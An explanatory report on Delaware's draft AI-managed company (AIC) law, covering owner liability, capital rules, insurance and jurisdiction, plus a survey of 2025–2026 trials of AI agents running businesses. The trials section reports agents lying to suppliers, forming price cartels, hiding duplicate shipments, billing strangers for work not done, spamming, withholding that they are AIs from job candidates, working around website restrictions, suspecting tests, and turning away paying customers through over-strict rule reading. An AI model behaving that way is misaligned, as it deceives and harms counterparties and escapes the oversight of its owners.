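Assume that the AIC met the other parts of the test before the fire and that Brandywine did nothing wrong itself.

Under what might be called the shield reading, the print shop can collect only from the AIC's assets. If it shared them proportionally with the other creditors, it would get about $279,000, or 14 per cent of its loss. It might get less, because the AIC would usually have to reimburse Brandywine's own legal costs too.

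The top-up reading relies on a different section, under which the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". A creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. To restore the balance after the fire, Brandywine would have to pay in more than $1.95 million. The print shop could then recover its whole loss, if Brandywine had the money.

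Even so, Dana's house would probably be safe. Only a Delaware entity can join the test, so the debt would fall on Brandywine Coffee LLC, which has limited liability of its own. If Brandywine had $500,000, the top-up duty could produce at most that amount. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but the draft doesn't expressly require them to remain so. Dana would owe the $1.95 million personally if legislators made Chapter 81 permanent and she owned an AIC in her own name.

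### Which reading would a court take?

The words "by way of contribution" seem to favour the owner, because making Brandywine pay $1.95 million into the AIC so that the AIC can pay the print shop looks very much like indirect liability of that kind. Other parts of the draft fit this view. The exceptions for fraud and for business outside the statement of purpose would add little if owners always had to cover their company's losses. The draft also caps the member's total liability for claims against a dissolved AIC at the value of what the member received in the winding up. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, has said the purpose of the form is to protect owners.

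The print shop would have good arguments too. The duty to add capital is mandatory, and the creditors' right to enforce it would be worth little if the shield defeated every claim. Strictly speaking, the print shop would be enforcing a debt that Brandywine owed to the AIC, rather than asking Brandywine to pay the AIC's own debt. Delaware's LLC law already makes this distinction. An LLC member who has promised to contribute $50,000 owes it despite limited liability, and in some cases a creditor who relied on the promise can enforce it. But that member owes only the amount promised, whereas the amount owed under the draft would grow with the loss.

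A court would probably try to give both rules some effect. It could treat the duty to "keep" an AIC adequately capitalized as a condition of staying in business. Brandywine would have to make up losses for as long as the AIC operated, but after a disaster it could close the company instead of paying for the damage. This compromise fits the rule that a court may dissolve an AIC with too little capital, but it appears nowhere in the draft. The print shop could reply that Brandywine already owed the money before it closed the AIC, and a judge might well enforce the duty as written.

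Lawyers do not appear to have discussed this conflict publicly. In *Alternative Entities*, a short post for corporate lawyers, Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would provide the intended protection, but does not give her reasons. Legislators could settle the conflict with one sentence that capped the duty or confirmed that it had no cap.

Their choice would affect how careful owners are, as well as how much victims collect. Suppose a $30,000 annual inspection would cut the yearly chance of the fire from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. It is worth doing, because it would prevent an average of $40,000 of damage a year. If Brandywine must cover the full $2 million, and can afford to, it gets all of that saving. But if it can lose only its $150,000 stake in the AIC, the inspection saves it an average of $3,000 a year, so it has little financial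 reason to pay for one.

### The missing number

Delaware has not set a minimum capital amount. The Delaware House of Representatives draft leaves the figure to the Secretary of State, with no floor, ceiling or criteria. If the shield holds, her decision could affect what victims collect more than any other rule. The table below shows what the print shop would receive from an AIC that owed $150,000 to others and had just enough assets to pass the test, if all the creditors shared in proportion to their claims.

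| Minimum capital amount | Assets the AIC needs (just over) | Print shop collects about |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $160,000 | $149,000 |
| $100,000 | $250,000 | $233,000 |
| $1 million | $1.15 million | $1.07 million |

A high minimum would keep small firms out. The AIC would have to hold the full amount in cash or something close to it, so if the minimum were $1 million, Dana would need to leave that much untouched and find more money for beans and wages. A low minimum would attract more companies, and the Secretary of State's own office would collect the annual tax from each.

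She could perhaps set different amounts for different businesses, but the draft does not require it. The draft also provides no transition period, so if she raised the figure during the test, an AIC that met the old figure could immediately fail to meet the new one.

### What insurance could add

Insurance could make much of this dispute unnecessary. If Brandywine Direct had a $2 million liability policy that covered the fire, the insurer would pay the print shop. The insurer's obligation would also offset the new debt on the AIC's balance sheet, so Brandywine might not have to add capital.

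The draft permits an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. The Sandbox Committee can attach conditions when it approves an applicant, so it could require insurance case by case.

Finding one might be difficult. PropertyCasualty360's *AI Risks and D&O Insurance* (2026) reported in January that AIG, WR Berkley and other insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from general liability policies, which cover accidents like the fire, and from directors' and officers' (D&O) policies, which cover claims of mismanagement. Firms exposed to AI risks were already facing premium increases of 15 to 25 per cent or more.

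The wording of some proposed exclusions would be especially bad for an AIC. The law firm Buchalter's guide *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) quotes a D&O exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". An ordinary coffee company with that clause might lose cover for its ordering software, but an AIC would lose cover for nearly everything because an AI agent runs the whole business.

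The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026) predicted in September that such exclusions were unlikely to spread while insurers were competing for customers with low prices and generous terms. The law firm Fenwick warns, however, that insurers can also reduce cover less visibly by narrowing the definitions in their standard policies.

An AIC would also be an unusual customer for insurers. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*, insurers now look for strong audit trails and for human oversight of AI. The AIC would have an audit trail, since its agent must document its actions, but by definition the agent works without routine human supervision. An AIC would also have no directors or officers to insure, which may be why The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* says the form is arguably "an entirely new challenge" for D&O insurers.

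*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that offers insurance for damage caused by AI agents. A no-fault scheme, which Delaware's draft does not create, would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (ARI, 2025) discusses such schemes as an alternative to liability.

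### Customers who were warned and neighbours who were not

A hotel that bought from Brandywine Direct would know about the shield, because the AIC must disclose it before any deal. The hotel could ask for proof of insurance, refuse to pay until delivery or demand a guarantee from Brandywine. The print shop would have no warning and no chance to bargain. Yet under the shield, both could recover only from the AIC's assets.

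The admission process also favours the hotel. Brandywine's application would have to cover the risks to both, but the committee would have to consider only whether the plan protected counterparties.

The print shop's lawyer could argue that the shield does not apply to the fire. The AIC must tell counterparties that it and its owner have liability protections "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation", and the print shop made no transaction. The draft makes Chapter 81 subject to the chapter containing this phrase, which strengthens the argument. But the phrase appears only in a list of disclosures, and the shield itself has no such limit. A court would more likely treat the phrase as loose drafting than as a major exception for bystanders.

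### Proving fault and suing the developer

The calculations above assume that the AIC is liable for the fire, which the print shop would have to prove. If an employee carelessly starts a fire at work, the employer normally has to pay. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies "only when the employee has committed a tort". A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence, and it is doubtful that software can commit one when it has no legal duty to be careful.

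The draft deals with part of this problem by presuming that an AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, but it has no matching rule for carelessness. A court would probably ask what a reasonable human manager would have done, because the draft makes the AI the AIC's agent and assumes that an AIC can be liable in tort. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes another approach, a new legal fiction for tracing blame when an AI system acts independently but is not a legal person.

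The print shop could also sue the company that developed the AI. The draft's shield protects the member but not the developer, whose liability would depend on other law that is unsettled. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that developers cannot fully anticipate what their agents will do, which makes the developers' carelessness harder to show. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the rule should depend on the use and the type of harm. They would choose among negligence, products liability (which usually concerns defects), strict liability (which does not depend on carelessness) and rules made by legislators.

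The print shop might argue that a model is defective if it ignores a temperature limit. The developer could reply that it supplied a general-purpose model and that Dana chose to connect it to a roaster. If other firms had supplied the agent software and the roaster's controls, each could blame the others. *How to Count AIs* stresses the difficulty of working out which AI did what, which a court has to do before deciding which developer should pay. An AIC's log would help, at least for its own agent.

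Brandywine Direct might have a claim against the developer too, though the contract for renting the model might well cap the damages. The print shop never signed that contract, so the cap would not normally bind the shop.

### Would a separate company help victims?

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI agents should have companies of their own. *How to Count AIs* supports the idea partly because lawsuits could then influence the AI itself. The corporation it proposes would own the resources its AIs needed to reach their goals, so the AIs would have a reason to avoid losing those resources in court. Delaware's AIC fits this theory poorly. Its owner could take out spare profits and replace the agent at any time, so the agent might have little stake in the company's money.

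Brensing (2026) also favours a legal structure for AI, one that emphasises cooperation between humans and AI systems over control. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development and may eventually provide some evidence.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that whoever deploys an AI agent should be held responsible for what it does. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes him as saying that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies". An AIC could not blame its agent that way. But if Brandywine really deploys the agent, the shield would give Brandywine much of the protection Schneier objects to. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

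Whether victims would be better off with an AIC depends on how the firm would otherwise have run its agent. Dana could already run an agent through an LLC with almost no assets and Luis as manager in name only. The print shop would have no guaranteed reserve to claim from that LLC, so an AIC would be an improvement. But suppose a hospital group with $500 million in assets moved a risky agent out of its main company and into an AIC with $300,000. Patients the agent harmed would lose access to most of the $500 million unless they could prove the group's own fault or a court enforced the top-up duty.

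### Which court, and which state's law

Only the Court of Chancery could hear disputes over an AIC's deals, so a hotel with a large claim for damages would lose the chance of a jury trial. The hotel might argue that this violates the right to a jury in Delaware's constitution.

The draft gives the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute "in connection with" a transaction and does not limit the rule to the parties. If the fire began while the agent was roasting a hotel's order, the AIC's lawyers might try to move the print shop's case there, even though the print shop made no deal and never agreed to that court.

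Delaware generally could not stop another state's courts from hearing a case about harm in that state. The test is meant for Delaware's market, but software can easily do damage elsewhere. If the agent deleted an Ohio firm's database while trying to collect an unpaid bill, an Ohio judge might have to decide which state's law determines whether Brandywine pays. The draft says that another state's law may govern the AIC's own liability for torts, but it does not say this about the owner's liability.

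Many states leave a company's internal management to the law of its home state, and they also have statutes that apply that law to the liability of an out-of-state LLC's owners. An AIC is not an LLC, so those statutes might not cover it. LLCs faced similar doubts when only a few states recognized them.

Some scholars want courts to defer less to the home state. Sterk, in *Internal Affairs Revisited*, would treat deference as a flexible standard, especially when a business operates entirely in one state but has incorporated in another. Lipton (2023), in *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine*, argues that another state's law should prevail when that state has a "materially greater interest". Both were writing about how companies govern themselves, but the Ohio firm would have an even better case for local law than a shareholder would, because it never chose to deal with a Delaware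 company. States that deny legal personhood to AI might be particularly reluctant to honour the shield, although the legal person would be the AIC, not its agent.

If the Ohio court rejected the AIC's shield, it would probably still respect Brandywine's, because Brandywine is an ordinary LLC. The Ohio firm could then collect from Dana's coffee business but not take her house, unless it proved she had done something wrong herself or persuaded the court to pierce Brandywine's veil too.

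## 2025 and 2026: how AI agents have done when given a business to run

The Sandbox Committee would have some evidence for judging whether an agent was fit to run a business. Researchers have been giving agents businesses to run since 2025, first in simulations and then with real money. By December 2026 the best agents were making steady profits in simulation, but most of the real businesses they ran had lost money. Some agents had lied to suppliers or billed strangers for work they never did.

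Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. According to IntuitionLabs, the startup wants to build "the Safe Autonomous Organization" and to prepare for a future in which AI agents run whole businesses. Andon Labs has its own platform for such businesses, Pion, so it gains from public interest in them, but it has reported failures frankly.

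### A simulated vending machine

In 2025 Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. Some models did well for a while and then lost track of what they were doing. According to Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders said on a podcast that Anthropic's model Claude once tried to call the FBI over the machine's ordinary $2 daily fee.

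Andon Labs has since replaced that test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500, has one simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the vending machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season and weather. Some suppliers try to cheat the model or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The run ends if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

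OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. Progress has been fast, with Grok 4.3 finishing on $35 and its successor, Grok 4.7, on $10,537. All of these balances are far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has calculated a good strategy would make. They also exclude the cost of running the model, which was $810 a year for Astra and $104 for Sol.

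Unlike a real shop, a simulation can put several models through the same year and repeat it. But its customers are formulas, and a model may work out that it is in a test. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth after suspecting throughout the simulated year that it was being tested. The model recalled details of the published paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected that the event was staged. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

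### Lying to suppliers

A healthy bank balance also doesn't show how an agent made the money. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and emailed the results to a new supplier as the real prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price.

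Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up. Even by that test, all three models in the September trial lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

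Some agents also fixed prices. In a version of the test where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it had recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements. An earlier post, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, reported cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations with Claude Fable 5. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

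The agents didn't need to do any of this to make money. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and never lied. In the same competitive test, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. But Andon Labs had told the agents that only the bank balance mattered, and an owner who gave an AIC's agent the same goal would risk the same behavior.

### Claude's shop in Anthropic's office

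In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat message, while people restocked the shop.

The shop lost money. By Anthropic's account, Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees talk it into discounts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for about $15.

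Andon Labs had similar trouble with the other vending agents it ran that year. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold credits toward future happy-hour purchases, in effect borrowing from its customers on terrible terms.

For the next phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer Claude models, gave the shopkeeper agent better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added a second agent as chief executive. It also required the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that weeks with a loss had become rare. The checks seem to have helped more than the chief executive, which approved most requests for lenient treatment.

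A related trial at *The Wall Street Journal* went much worse. Claude ran a newsroom kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000, again under an AI chief executive. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that reporters "systematically manipulated the bot into giving away its entire inventory for free". Most customers would not try so hard, but a company that advertises its AI manager in its name would attract some who did, and they would have more to gain than free items from a kiosk.

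### Andon Market

The longest-running public example is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that opened in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.

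Luna designed the brand, chose the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It sees the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and telephone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, states that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board". Its examples from one week include approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work on commission, and changes to staff schedules. The post answered sceptics who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, but a few examples chosen by Luna can't replace those logs.

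People do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that in April, store lead Felix Johnson and other attendants were greeting customers and restocking shelves.

Luna had hired its own staff, advertising the jobs and interviewing candidates by phone. It did not tell some candidates that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An AI-written incident summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

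Luna also made more ordinary errors in its first weeks. It ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Claw Times reported that Luna got the staff schedule wrong for the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. After a camera image showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour, Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt "dystopian".

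#### The first dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The logs that Stan describes show that the decision depended heavily on people, though headlines presented it as an AI boss firing a human.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson said a human boss "would probably fire them much sooner".

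Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay. This protects the staff, but it also means the experiment hasn't tested what would happen if the shop had to pay them from its own earnings.

#### The shop's finances

Luna told the local television station KTVU that the shop could turn a profit in three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September Slashdot summed up a visit by the local news site SFGATE as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". SFGATE may have visited on a quiet day, but the costs are high for a shop that sells candles and board games. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the whole lease. If the rent came out of Luna's $100,000, it would use up the money in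 about 13 months, even with nothing spent on stock or wages.

Andon Labs still listed the shop among its real-world projects in December. A shop kept open for research can keep losing money for as long as its owner is willing to pay. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it. That is a little unfair, because Andon Labs has published embarrassing details that a pure advertisement would leave out, though the company chooses which details to release. A human manager might also have failed in that location with that rent, so one shop can't show how much of the loss is Luna's fault.

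### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm under a lead agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) reported that Mona had advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the job offers.

Mona was less good at stocking a kitchen. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

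According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. The same account describes Andon Labs' attempt to combine real and simulated trials by copying a real business into a simulation at a particular moment. Researchers can then replay that situation many times, and the realistic details make a model less likely to identify it as a test.

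### False invoices and spam

Bottleneck Labs, another research group, gave agents much more freedom. In July 2026 it put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app, for 24 hours. It gave the agent $350 and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The agent spent about $100 of the $350, but the total loss was $447, presumably because of the cost of running the model. The agent made several useful changes to the app's code but could not find a way to reach customers.

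The group then gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told it to make as much money as possible. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), none earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to bill strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Most of the other agents chose to sleep for much of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours at a stretch.

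### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial is also the closest to letting an AI set up and run a company. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each thought up and launched five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting and email. The rules barred unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

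| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2, which had done poorly in the vending simulation, sold energy-code reports to builders and same-day programmes for funerals, but every sale came from paid advertising. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $155 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63.

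These losses exclude the cost of running the models. But the businesses ran for only 77 hours, and many human founders would also be losing money at that point. The trial is stronger evidence that agents can now build a working shop and find a few customers than that they can never run one at a profit.

Some of the problems were legal. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. An AIC would solve the problem with terms of service, because its agent would have clear authority to make contracts for the company, but the agent would still have no birth date to give a website that expects a human customer.

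### Claude on real websites

Agents can also cause problems when they haven't been given a business to run. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

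In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic built and was running the model, so an ordinary business owner would probably find such a mistake even harder to spot.

### What Delaware's rules would have caught

If each of these businesses had been an AIC, the draft's duty to keep records would have preserved most of the evidence. Andon Labs found the false price histories by reading the models' emails and reasoning, and Delaware's officials could demand the same material. A supplier who sued over an invented quote could rely on the draft's presumption about what an agent knows, but would first have to suspect a lie without seeing the records.

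Records are also of little use if nobody reads them. Luna had the attendance policy in its memory but did not act on the worker's repeated lateness until a person told it to look.

The capital rules would do more about slow losses. If the minimum capital amount were $50,000 and Andon Market had started as an AIC with $100,000 in cash, the owner would have had to put in more money or risk losing some of its protection once the shop's cash fell below $50,000, while the shop could still pay its suppliers. The rules would do nothing about an agent that harmed other people without losing much money itself. Qwen's false invoices could have made an AIC look richer, because unpaid invoices count as assets until somebody notices they are worthless. The separate requirement to hold cash would be harder to meet by accident, because an unpaid invoice is not cash.

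The statement of purpose would have ruled out very little of this conduct. Buying a PlayStation or a live fish probably falls outside the business of selling snacks, but buying too many candles, buying eggs for a café and lying about the price of soda are all well within the business concerned. Officials could stop an agent for sending false invoices, but under the draft's ban on deceptive trade practices rather than the limit on the company's purpose.

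Most of the real businesses sold mainly to individuals, and the draft appears to exclude individuals as customers, so these businesses are only a rough guide to a Delaware test. Business buyers might be harder to mislead, but their orders would be larger.

The trials also had a safeguard that the draft does not guarantee. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, employs the staff and reviewed the dismissal, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the false invoices. In an AIC, the landlord and employees could have contracts with the AIC itself, and the liability shield would then protect the owner from their claims.

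## July to December 2026: the public case, the congressional inquiry and the replies

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the public case for the AIC on 14 July 2026 in a *Fortune* commentary with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai. They argued that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready for them, and that a ban would fail. They also argued that putting an agent inside a company would give the people it harms somebody to sue. They warned that if the United States offers no lawful way to do this business, it will move offshore.

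### Will agents trade anyway?

The commentary is right that agents can already do business. They ran shops and online stores in 2025 and 2026, though most of these businesses lost money. Some large firms are interested too. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that he wanted OpenAI to become the first big company with an AI in charge.

But all of these agents are run by someone, as Luna is by Andon Labs, so they can trade under existing law as the tools of existing companies. Delaware has good reason to decide who is responsible for agents that trade, but it could do so with a single rule that assigns responsibility to whoever deploys the agent.

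### Would a ban fail?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez gave no example of a ban that had failed, and whether a ban works depends on what a state tries to ban. Delaware could hardly stop an anonymous program from renting a server with cryptocurrency. It could much more easily forbid companies on its own register to hand every decision to software, because it can cancel their registration. Even so, Lynn LoPucki's work supports the commentary on this point, since a company that Delaware turned away could register in another state and trade much as before.

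Delaware has options besides a ban and an AIC. Legislators could leave the law alone, and Dana Reed would go on using an agent while her cousin Luis held the manager's job. Or they could test agents in a sandbox without shielding the owners from liability, as Utah does. The commentary doesn't discuss this second option, which matters most to anyone an agent might injure.

### Would victims have somebody to sue?

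Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". A hotel with an invoice from Brandywine Direct AIC would have such a target, because it would know the company's name and could serve papers on its registered agent.

Victims who never dealt with the company would get less help. Suppose an agent breaks into a Wilmington dentist's computer and deletes the patient list. The dentist may find an internet address in the computer's records but no company name, because the draft requires an AIC to identify itself only to its counterparties. *How to Count AIs* raises this difficulty about network crimes that nobody intended, where even the user may be only vaguely aware of what happened. Delaware could help by requiring every agent to attach its AIC's registration number to whatever it sends.

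An ordinary LLC also gives a victim somebody to sue. The AIC would add a cash reserve and a log, but would give its owner stronger protection in return. The commentary stated that the shield exists "only for participants that follow the rules", which makes it sound more conditional than it is. Under the draft, an owner whose AIC kept no log would still have the shield, although officials could close the company.

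### Would the trade move offshore?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that without the AIC, the activity would move to "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". They did not name any business that had left or threatened to leave.

A fraudster who wanted anonymity would not apply for an AIC. An honest business has little to gain from going offshore, because it needs a bank account, customers who trust it and a court that will make those customers pay. It can also form a Delaware LLC in an afternoon. The test could not cover much of the world's anonymous trade, because a committee would admit firms one at a time, mainly to sell in a state of about one million people.

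A longer-term version of the argument is more persuasive. If AICs became common, banks and online marketplaces might begin asking every business with an AI manager for its registration number. Agents without one would then have trouble trading, much as a company without a tax number has trouble opening a bank account. This would take years and would depend on banks and marketplaces choosing to ask, since the draft doesn't require it.

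### The lesson of earlier company forms

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also wrote that people objected to the modern corporation when it was new, and later to the series LLC (one company divided into compartments with separate debts) and the public benefit corporation (which must weigh the public good as well as profit). All three then spread widely. Their spread is weak evidence that they were good for the public, because states earn fees from registrations and have a reason to copy any form that attracts more.

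The history of the LLC also gives Delaware little reason to hurry, despite Mark Cuban's advice to Governor Matt Meyer that the first state to market "makes a killing." Wyoming created the first American LLC in 1977. Delaware didn't follow until 1992, yet LLCs now make up most of its register.

The commentary ends by claiming that democratically made law is "the ultimate source of AI alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). Law can set out for developers and owners what their agents ought to do, but getting an agent to comply is a separate problem, as Claude Opus 5 showed when it formed price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations.

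### Comer's letter

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the AIC. In the headline of his news release, which Targeted News Service carried the next day, he announced an investigation into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's involvement, and gave Meyer until 9 November to supply them. TechSpot reported that he also warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

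His main charge was that owners and investors could escape responsibility for what their AI did. The draft's text supports this charge for many kinds of harm, but not for fraud or for business that the owner should have known was outside the company's purpose.

Comer also suspected anticompetitive regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it and uses that influence against its rivals. The public evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The Next Web had objected to the *Fortune* article's joint authorship, but both authors signed it under their own titles, and the draft does not require an AIC to buy anything from Norm Ai.

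The committee's powers give better grounds for suspicion. It could excuse an AIC from a licence that the AIC's competitors still had to pay for, and the competitors could not appeal. The Delaware House of Representatives draft also has no conflict-of-interest rule to stop an AI company's employee from taking one of the two seats for people with AI experience, or from voting on an application by one of the company's customers. The state's general ethics law might require such a member to abstain, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding a rule to the bill.

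Comer's case was easiest to make on transparency, because the draft would keep firms' applications and reports from the public. But he had asked how officials and companies prepared the programme, and those provisions would not cover that. They apply to firms in the programme, which doesn't exist yet.

### How Delaware answered, and what Congress can do

Meyer's office told the technology site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot. The deadline passed on 9 November, and neither Meyer nor the committee appears to have published a fuller reply. Delaware may have answered privately, since committees don't always publish the replies they receive.

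A chairman's letter is a request, so Meyer could legally decline it. Comer often begins inquiries with such letters. In March he wrote to Uber, Lyft, Instacart and two travel companies to ask how they used personal data to set prices, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence to Set Prices for Consumers* (2026).

The committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. If an official defied it, the House could vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, or it could sue. Delaware would probably object that Congress has no right to supervise how a state writes its laws. Courts have rarely ruled on congressional subpoenas to state officials, so the outcome would be uncertain. The Supreme Court requires a congressional investigation to serve a legislative purpose, and Comer's warning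 about a federal bill helps him meet that test.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its committees' unanswered requests and subpoenas lapse with it. Whoever chairs the committee next would have to decide whether to restart the inquiry.

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides Delaware's, but it can't order the state's legislature to reject the bill, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not command state legislatures. For example, it could make the owner of any company with an AI manager liable for harm the company does across state lines. Delaware could still have AICs, but their owners would lose much of their protection from liability. Congress has intervened in company registration before, with a 2021 law that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, although the Treasury stopped applying it to American companies in 2025.

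### Is the shield too generous?

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made an objection much like Comer's. He told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and its justification underdeveloped, TechSpot reported. The *Fortune* commentary supports his second point, because it explains why an agent should have a legal form but not why the agent's owner needs protection from the company's debts.

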